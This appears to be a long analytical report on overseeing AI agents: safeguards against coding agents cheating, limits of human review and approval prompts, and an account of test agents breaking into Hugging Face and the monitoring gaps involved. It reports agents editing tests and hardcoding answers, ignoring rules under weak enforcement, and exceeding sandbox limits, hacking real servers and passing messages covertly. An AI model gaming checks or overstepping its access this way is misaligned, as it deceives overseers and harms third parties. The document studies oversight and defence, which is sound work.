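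These results don't show that the safeguards were harmless for Flash either. With 45 runs in each arrangement, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's effect ranges from about 12 percentage points less cheating to 25 points more. The drop from 11 cheating runs to 8 with both safeguards could also be luck. Flash never used the escalation channel when it had both safeguards, so sending reports can't explain the drop.

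Gomez found a larger rise with a simpler single measure, a short passage in the prompt telling agents not to cheat, without the policy document or the channel. Across all models, cheating fell to 16.9%, but Flash cheated in 22 of 45 runs (48.9%), twice its baseline. Taken alone, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But eight models each faced three single measures, which gave 24 chances to find such a rise, and the probability of at least one occurring by chance could be as high as 30%.

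In 16 of those 22 runs, Flash edited the test files but submitted a solution that a separate check confirmed was correct. In the other six, it wrote expected answers into its code, the same number as with no safeguard. With the policy alone, edits rose from five to nine, while written-in answers fell from six to five. The apparent harm was therefore more edits to tests that really were broken.

Gomez decided before the analysis to count every edit as cheating, and a firm might reasonably agree. Across all models, agents disclosed only 3 of 95 edits in their submitted answers, so the firm would be left with altered tests it didn't know about. If edits accompanied by a correct solution don't count, the totals become 55 runs with neither safeguard, 38 with the channel alone, 17 with the policy alone and 13 with both. The gains from each safeguard alone still add up to more than the gain from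 using both, 55 runs compared with 42.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that telling AI agents how a rule is enforced can backfire, and that the effect is too large to be chance. The study set up twelve models as purchasing assistants and told them that a state regulation required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest overall charged $2,800. With only the rule in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified vendor every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model chose one in only 34% of trials. Gemma 4 31B's rate fell from 100% to 48%.

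The fine equaled the price difference, so breaking the rule would have cost the firm nothing extra even if an audit had been certain. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time. Okamoto and her co-authors compare this to the fine for late parents in Haifa, which it closely resembles. But compliance didn't change in five of the twelve models, and some of the smaller falls in five others could be noise, because each figure comes from at most 25 trials.

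In this case, weak enforcement was worse than the rule alone, but probably still better than no rule. The uncertified vendors were cheaper and faster and offered better quality, so an agent unaware of the regulation would have had little reason to pick a certified one. The 34% compliance rate is likely higher than it would have been without the rule.

### Where the safeguards helped each other

The channel and the policy overlapped in preventing cheating, but the policy made agents use the channel more. Agents sent reports in 16.4% of runs (59 reports) with the channel alone and 26.4% (95 reports) with both, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports rose from 7 to 21. The firmer wording of the combined prompt may have caused part of the increase.

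Adding the channel to the policy produced 95 reports but prevented only 16 cheating runs, so most reports probably came from agents that would have behaved honestly anyway. Of the 154 runs with a report, 152 involved no cheating. This fits Gomez's view that the channel redirects agents that would otherwise cheat, but it is weaker evidence for that view if the agents using the channel were mostly honest already.

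The agents' reports were still valuable, because 153 of the 154 named the right defect, compared with 86% of the alerts from software that monitored the agents' visible reasoning and code comments. That software found the actual defect in 275 of the 720 runs where those were available, or 38.2%. Counting the agents' reports as well raises this to 348 runs, or 48.3%. Adding a second source of detections could not have lowered the figure, but 73 extra detections is a worthwhile gain. Agents that compete with one another might file less honest reports.

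By the usual test, monitoring and escalation were substitutes here. Monitoring found 275 defects and agents' reports found 153, a sum of 428, but together they found only 348. The earlier description of monitoring and escalation as links in a chain applies when escalation carries a monitor's alert to a person. In this case, agents reported problems themselves, so their reports were a second detector that didn't depend on the monitor. A firm without monitoring could therefore benefit from an agent reporting channel straight away, provided somebody reads the reports.

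The clearest sign of complementarity is in running costs. Adjusted for model and problem, the cost of a run rose by 14% with the policy alone and by about 4% with the channel alone. If those effects multiplied, a run with both would cost 19% more than one with neither, but it cost 4% less. Given the published margins of error, this interaction is probably too large to be chance. Gomez's explanation is that the policy makes agents deliberate over a conflict they can't resolve, and the channel gives them a way out. The saving is small, since an average run cost about 55 cents.

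### Other experiments with two measures

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a different pair of measures on teams of nine agents. Each team had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. Meeting both goals was impossible. Teams sacrificed safety more often than a single agent did, partly because each agent kept to its own part of the work.

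One measure was a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. The other was a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. The document alone raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 15.2 percentage points, the lead alone by 26.4, and the two together by 31.8. The combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 41.6 points, so these measures also look like substitutes.

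The safety lead and the document overlapped even though they seem to work in different ways. With a safety lead, agents were more likely to test the complete system, find the missed patients and try to fix the problem. The document had no such effect, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their individual decisions. Practices that do different jobs can evidently still be substitutes. Both may have helped recover the same missed patients, so each added less when the other was in place.

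However, only the combination worked reliably across the five models. The safety lead had uneven effects on two of them, and the document helped inconsistently. A firm that can't predict how its model will respond, or that changes models every few months, may want both measures for that reason alone. Gomez's results are similar. The number of models that never cheated was zero with neither safeguard, one with the channel, four with the policy and six with both. Since 6 + 0 is more than 1 + 4, the safeguards are complements if the goal is to eliminate cheating, though only by one model.

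Ozer and colleagues also varied two things at once, a teammate's message and a notice that a human auditor would review the team's chat. With a silent teammate and no notice, 64.3% of agents cheated. The rate fell to 61.4% with the notice alone, 59.0% with an honest teammate alone, and 52.4% with both. Together, the two safeguards reduced cheating by 11.9 points, which is 3.7 more than the sum of their separate reductions (2.9 and 5.3), as we would expect if they were complements. But each rate comes from 210 agents, so a difference of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance.

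Telling agents that an auditor was reading the chat also raised the share who discussed their tasks there from 3.2% to 6.3%, although they were not supposed to do so. Most of the posts pointed out the broken test, and some were addressed to the team lead. These agents had no escalation channel, and some of them apparently used the monitored chat as one. Counting only rule violations would therefore give the misleading impression that monitoring had backfired.

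A single measure is sometimes enough. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. Telling agents that an auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. But when the prompt said that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test, agents cheated in none of the 280 runs. This instruction worked much better than Gomez's passage against cheating, probably because it told agents how to resolve the conflict instead of only forbidding one response to it. It works only if the firm can foresee the conflict, and the channel is more useful when the firm can't.

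A firm that adopts only one security filter for a group of agents can get most of the available protection or almost none, depending on which filter it chooses. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time without protection and 26.4% of the time with only fixed checks on message routing, format and permissions. Using only guards on the individual agents reduced the rate to 7.8%, and adding checks on what messages were about reduced it to 5.1%.

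*Wink* (2026) comes closer to testing a chain, and it used live traffic from a coding agent. In one group, software detected misbehaviour but did nothing about it. In the other, it also steered the agent back on course. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.61% of 3,864 checks in the first group and 15.14% of 4,168 in the second. Silent detection can't change what an agent does, so the first group is a reasonable stand-in for a group with no safeguard, which the study didn't include. The software couldn't have started correcting the agent without first detecting misbehaviour.

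## Does human review work on its own?

Human review on its own catches some of an AI agent's mistakes, but fewer than half in most experiments. Reviewers without support often don't know what to check, stop paying attention after many harmless cases, or have little to gain from finding a problem. Review can also increase harm when people overrule a system that is better at the task than they are, or when a firm takes more risks because a person signs off.

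### What a reviewer needs

To stop a bad action, a reviewer needs the information, skill, time and authority described earlier, plus a reason to make the effort. The table shows how far logging, monitoring and escalation meet these needs.

| Need | What the other practices supply | What they can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Logging records what the agent did, and monitoring points to what looks wrong | What the user wanted, if nobody wrote it down |
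| Skill | Escalation can send a case to someone who understands it | The expertise itself |
| Time | Monitoring reduces the number of cases, and escalation can hold an action until someone decides | Enough reviewers |
| Authority | Escalation reaches someone who can stop the agent | Managers who accept the delay |
| Motivation | Monitoring raises the share of cases that contain a real problem | Pay or praise for finding it |

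The other practices address information, time and authority fairly well, but they address skill and motivation only indirectly. A firm could have all four practices and still get little from a reviewer who can't read the code or doesn't care whether it works.

### Checking the wrong things

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, try their own inputs or question the agent. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results,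 or 39%.

| Step | Cases that reached it, out of 71 | Share of cases from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Tested something specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. Each step in the table depends on the one before, and people did worst at choosing what to test. In 23 cases, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They did some extra checking in 92% of cases, so laziness doesn't explain this. A monitor that pointed out an untested requirement might help more than an instruction to be careful, though the study didn't include such a monitor.

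The participants also usually couldn't tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. If reviewers had escalated only the cases they were unsure about, they would have escalated few of these.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

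In two other tasks, the agent's code failed the required checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily spotted these faults. This suggests that an alert helps, although participants also couldn't move on until the checks passed. The alert may have made them more attentive for a while. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so the drop is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

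Professional developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

### Does a better log help?

A clearer record of an agent's work might help reviewers who don't know where to look. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

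The first study used the existing log. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the agent answered incorrectly in 10 of the 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log recorded three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added two, and the participant believed it.

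The researchers then tested several summaries of the log. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable.

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the log and compared the new version with the original. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version. They took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new version, compared with 271 with the original. But they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

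The study is too small to show how large that rise is, but there is a plausible reason for it. The checklist repeated the agent's account, so a requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met appeared with a green tick. To catch errors, a reviewer probably needs a record that doesn't depend on that account, such as the contents of the shopping cart.

### Approval fatigue

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers who review an agent's finished work also have to decide whether it may run a command or open a file, often in the middle of the same task. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these permission prompts, and its figure for August 2026 was 97%. When the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

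Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic got better evidence by planting dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 testers, who refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones. But people who click quickly are also more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which could explain part of the drop.

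In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The prompts also often contain little information to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it allows the agent to run everything in the script.

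Users also tend to abandon review that depends on constant prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They appear to replace approval with their own monitoring, which works only if they can see what the agent is doing.

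Weak review can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose a developer who costs $100 an hour answers 100 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. That time costs about $7,000 over 250 working days. If the developer stops 14% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the agent would have to attempt about $50,000 of damage a year for review to break even.

One way to reduce that burden is to ask people for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that running the agent in a sandbox, which confines it to an environment where it can do little damage, cut approval prompts by 84%. Another option is to have people approve plans instead of individual commands. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more closely, although many rejections may only mean that the person preferred a different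 approach.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Reviewers can also fail because they trust the system too much and accept its suggestions even when they are wrong, a tendency called automation bias. This reduces the benefit of a second opinion, so a person and an AI system working together may do worse than one of them would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, human-AI combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone. People sometimes misquote the first result as a finding that pairs do worse than either partner.

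Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up in which AI agents found and analysed 420 papers on generative AI. As before, human-AI combinations beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had the data for the second figure. The second comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because it uses whichever partner scored higher in the same experiment, which favours lucky scores.

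For a firm that will use the agent anyway, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone. The 2024 analysis found that a person and an AI together did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

This is the best evidence that human involvement can do harm, but it doesn't apply to every kind of review. In most of the experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who can only approve or refuse an agent's command has less power to do damage. A wrong refusal usually delays useful work, which lowers net value, but it rarely causes serious damage such as the loss of a database.

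### What helps reviewers, and what makes them over-rely

*AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this is only a correlation. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), tested one such division directly, on the task of judging whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The majority view of paid raters working without the checker was right 80.6% of the time.

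The raters were right about 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The confidence score worked like a monitor for an AI agent, and handing sentences to the raters worked like escalation.

With neither safeguard, accuracy is 87.7%, and flagging doubtful sentences doesn't change that if nobody checks them. Accuracy is 80.6% when people decide every sentence and 89.3% when they decide only the flagged ones. Human judgement therefore lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points without flagging and raises it by 1.6 points with flagging, so by this rough test the two are complements. But these raters didn't see the AI's answers, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing the AI's judgement rather than reviewing it.

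Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help for raters on the doubtful sentences. The only one that significantly raised overall accuracy showed raters the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked as evidence, but not its verdict. This help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and made little difference when it was wrong (64.0% with help, 61.5% without). Adding these raters to the divided system brought its accuracy to 91.3%.

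Other kinds of help led raters to rely too much on the AI. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

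*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of safety tasks, found the same danger. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by agents. Without help, groups of three raters judged 62.5% of the items correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet judged 65.3% correctly. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a system that always chose the correct judgement when they disagreed would reach 78.0%.

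But raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had AI help. Their accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they chose from a list of its suggested answers. It fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when a different model split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Raters also recognized fewer of the unsafe plans. These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall. Still, both methods differed from the help that worked at DeepMind, which gave people evidence to judge rather than answers to accept.

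Shi and colleagues also had little success with dividing the work between humans and AI. They tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. Even with the best rule for each set-up, scores averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. This approach works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, and in these tasks it was a fairly poor one. Firms should therefore test a monitor on their own cases before relying on it to choose what people review.

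### Why rare errors are expensive to catch

Better AI can make human review harder to sustain, because the rarer the AI's errors, the more an employer has to pay to keep reviewers attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort and always finds an error if there is one, while approving without looking finds nothing. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus B whenever the final result is correct. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a careful reviewer gains B − 0.50 per case and a careless one gains (1 − p)B on average. Checking is worth the effort only if

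B > 0.50 / p

The bonus must be more than $5 if the AI is wrong in one case in 10, $50 if it is wrong in one in 100, and $500 if it is wrong in one in 1,000. If a missed error costs the firm $10,000, a check at the lowest error rate is worth $10 to the firm and takes 50 cents of effort. But the firm won't pay the $500 bonus, so this worthwhile check doesn't happen.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that better-designed bonuses don't solve the problem. If pay depends only on how accurate the results are, the amount needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. With a simple bonus, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For the most general schemes, and a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the lower bound they prove grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes 100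 times as large, but its logarithm only triples.

According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, firms may respond by delaying better AI, dropping human review, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The paradox applies mainly to people paid to review someone else's agent. A founder who checks an agent working on her own database bears the $10,000 loss herself, so she has a reason to look without a bonus, though she can still get tired.

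Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to catch. Suppose the employer deliberately makes the AI's answer wrong in 5% of cases and pays the reviewer a little over $10 for each planted error caught. A careful check then earns just over 50 cents on average, which makes up for the effort no matter how rare real errors become. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. When the AI is an agent, the planted action must also be harmless if someone approves it, as it was in Anthropic's study.

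Monitoring can reduce the problem too. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor performs like Anthropic's automated check, which missed 17% of overreaching actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. About one in six flagged actions would then be dangerous. By the same formula, the bonus needed to keep a reviewer attentive would fall from $500 to about $3, and the firm would pay it only on flagged cases. Monitoring therefore makes review affordable, which is a good reason to expect monitoring and review to be complements when people review only what the monitor flags. But nobody would review the 17% of dangerous actions that the monitor misses.

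Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn by working through cases where the AI fails, and who forget when they leave cases to it. The smallest share of cases they must work through themselves to keep their skill is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they forget. If φ is 20 times γ, people must work through 33% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, but 83% when it fails 1% of the time.

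That result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. The paper shows that if they learn a little, the share still rises as the AI improves, but perhaps only slightly. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as working through a failure, the two figures become about 8% and 9%. A firm that wants its reviewers to stay skilled should therefore find out how much they learn from routine checks.

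### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer who can't catch errors may still be held responsible for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control room light showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, not whether it had closed, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

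Elish's argument is about who is blamed for errors, not how many errors people catch. But the two are connected, because a firm that can blame a reviewer has less reason to fix the system. Dissanayake and colleagues make a related point about coding agents, which let people produce code they don't understand well enough to judge. An approve button makes those people formally responsible for the code without giving them the knowledge to judge it.

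Responsibility can make people more careful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That supports holding reviewers responsible for errors they could have caught. But responsibility doesn't help reviewers who lack the information to catch an error, and most participants in the silent-defect study were already making an effort.

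In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued more broadly that people generally can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. He also argued that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected, and both agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval.

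Other researchers accept much of the evidence but not the conclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that developers and employers should support reviewers better, for example by rotating staff, training them to recognize fatigue and making sure they keep practising their skills. Jain and colleagues add that people may still catch errors that AI checkers miss, and that an AI checker could be untrustworthy. These researchers defend well-supported review, which is compatible with Green's criticism of rules that only require a person to be present.

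A harder objection is that some organizations would use the AI system with or without a reviewer, in which case even poor review prevents some harm. Green's claim that review makes things worse holds only if the promise of review increases risky use by more than the earlier threshold, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of harm that reviewers catch. If they catch 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold is about 16%. If they catch 39%, as in the silent-defect study, it is about 65%. For tired reviewers who catch 5%, it is about 5%.

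No known study has measured how much a promise of human review increases the use of AI. The evidence therefore supports calling unaided review weak, and nearly useless once reviewers are tired, but not harmful in general. Green's argument is most convincing where the promise of review leads an agency to automate decisions it would otherwise leave to people. It is less convincing for coding agents, because many developers already run them with approval prompts switched off.

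## What do logs and alerts achieve if nobody acts on them?

Logs and alerts do almost nothing to prevent harm at the time unless someone acts on them. In the seven weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI's staff had three warnings about the agents' behavior, but their responses didn't prevent the break-in. Logs can still help investigators work out afterwards what happened and why.

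### What OpenAI was watching

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, without open access to the internet. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers use.

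OpenAI already monitored many of its internal agents with software that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. For those tests, the company had also turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Some of the agents with the fewest restrictions were therefore among the least closely monitored.

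OpenAI could still see some of what happened in the tests. A separate security tool monitored the network for suspicious activity, and the company kept transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Its staff learned of trouble four times.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert still didn't know about the message board |
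| 27 June | The security tool flagged unusual scanning of the network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, blocked the routes they had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

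OpenAI's response on 5 July did some good. It removed the agents' credentials and reported the software flaw to the product's maker. But agents were back on the internet by 8 July, three days before the break-in, and OpenAI didn't discover the break-in until more than a week after it began. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

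The people on call on 27 June read the alert, investigated it and traced it to the right test, but decided that the test could go on. Inattention caused by too many alerts doesn't seem to explain that decision. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so the scanning probably looked less alarming than it would have elsewhere. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the responders had little to guide them.

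The May warning failed at an earlier step because one team's findings never reached the people who needed them in July. If those people had known that agents were passing messages to one another, they might have treated the outage as the work of a group that would try again, not just as a damaged service to repair.

In the chain model, escalation was the weakest link both times. That fits the view that monitoring and escalation are complements, but a single incident with no comparison group can't establish it. The incident also doesn't show that partial oversight increased the harm. Without the alert on 5 July, the agents would presumably have kept the control they had gained in June. The restart on 7 July could reflect false assurance, if staff trusted their repairs too much, but OpenAI might have run the tests that week anyway.

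### Would a better monitor have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI says that if the monitoring system it had in place by late August had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their written reasoning. One noted that using a leaked key against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then reasoned that it still needed a solution.

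The network alert on 27 June showed responders only that something was scanning machines. A line of reasoning like that one would have shown them what the agent was trying to do and that it had identified this as probably out of bounds. Better monitoring might therefore have helped people decide sooner and more easily.

OpenAI's claim still needs some caution because by August the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and the system it would have had in July might have done worse. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

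Even a day's warning would have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the test, but the staff on call on 27 June let it continue.

### How OpenAI now monitors its own agents

OpenAI changed both the monitoring and what follows an alert. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. The monitors check for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security.

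Under its new escalation rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Even if both steps took the full time, the agents would have about an hour before the pause. At Hugging Face, they needed nearly 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines.

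The second time limit matters because it reverses the default. On 27 June the test continued because nobody was persuaded that it had to stop, but under the new rule that uncertainty would stop it. A false alarm that staff can't resolve in time would also halt somebody's research, which gives a firm with this rule more reason to pay for an accurate monitor. OpenAI limits the rule to its most severe alerts.

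The company also plans to let software end a test when nobody answers a page. In November 2026, it introduced a related tool, Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI had trouble stopping work quickly in July. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym tests soon after the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI didn't report that all work with that family of models was shut down until the 23rd, and it found another version still running on the 29th.

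Monitoring tools can also become targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. The agents don't seem to have used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, and it raised the alert that led to their discovery. But a firm that relies on one monitor should keep that monitor's credentials where the monitored agents can't access them.

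According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta reported similar trouble in the following weeks, both saying that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Outsiders may soon know more about how well OpenAI's new arrangements work, because OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR and three other groups would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

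### A review that went no further

A company can also examine an alert properly and still not tell anyone who might prevent the harm. Police said an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

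This case involves a person using a chatbot, not an agent acting on its own, but the steps were much the same. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

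OpenAI employees discussed calling the police before the shooting, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. The company contacted the police after the shooting, as *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) records. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

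OpenAI had logging, monitoring, human review and an internal route to people who could close an account, but it lacked a rule that would have sent this case to the police. Closing an account stops someone from using one product. That is useful against misuse of the product but a weak response to a person who may be planning violence. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have needed grounds to act on chat messages eight months in advance.

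O'Leary wrote that the company had already loosened its criteria, so that a case could qualify for referral even if the user never mentioned a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that the company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a longer process in which trained staff examine what the software flags, a smaller number of serious cases get a deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company says it notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

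Looser criteria also expose more people who would never have hurt anyone. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that AI companies should be more open rather than make more reports to the police. The figures published so far don't settle the matter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that number. Without one, we can't tell how much the new criteria changed, and the count doesn't show how many referrals helped.

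Each referral is also an alert to a police force with limited time. If OpenAI sends many more weak cases, officers may take longer to reach the serious ones.

### How many alerts can people read?

Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It therefore raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones a day, so only about one alert in 112 is for a harmful action.

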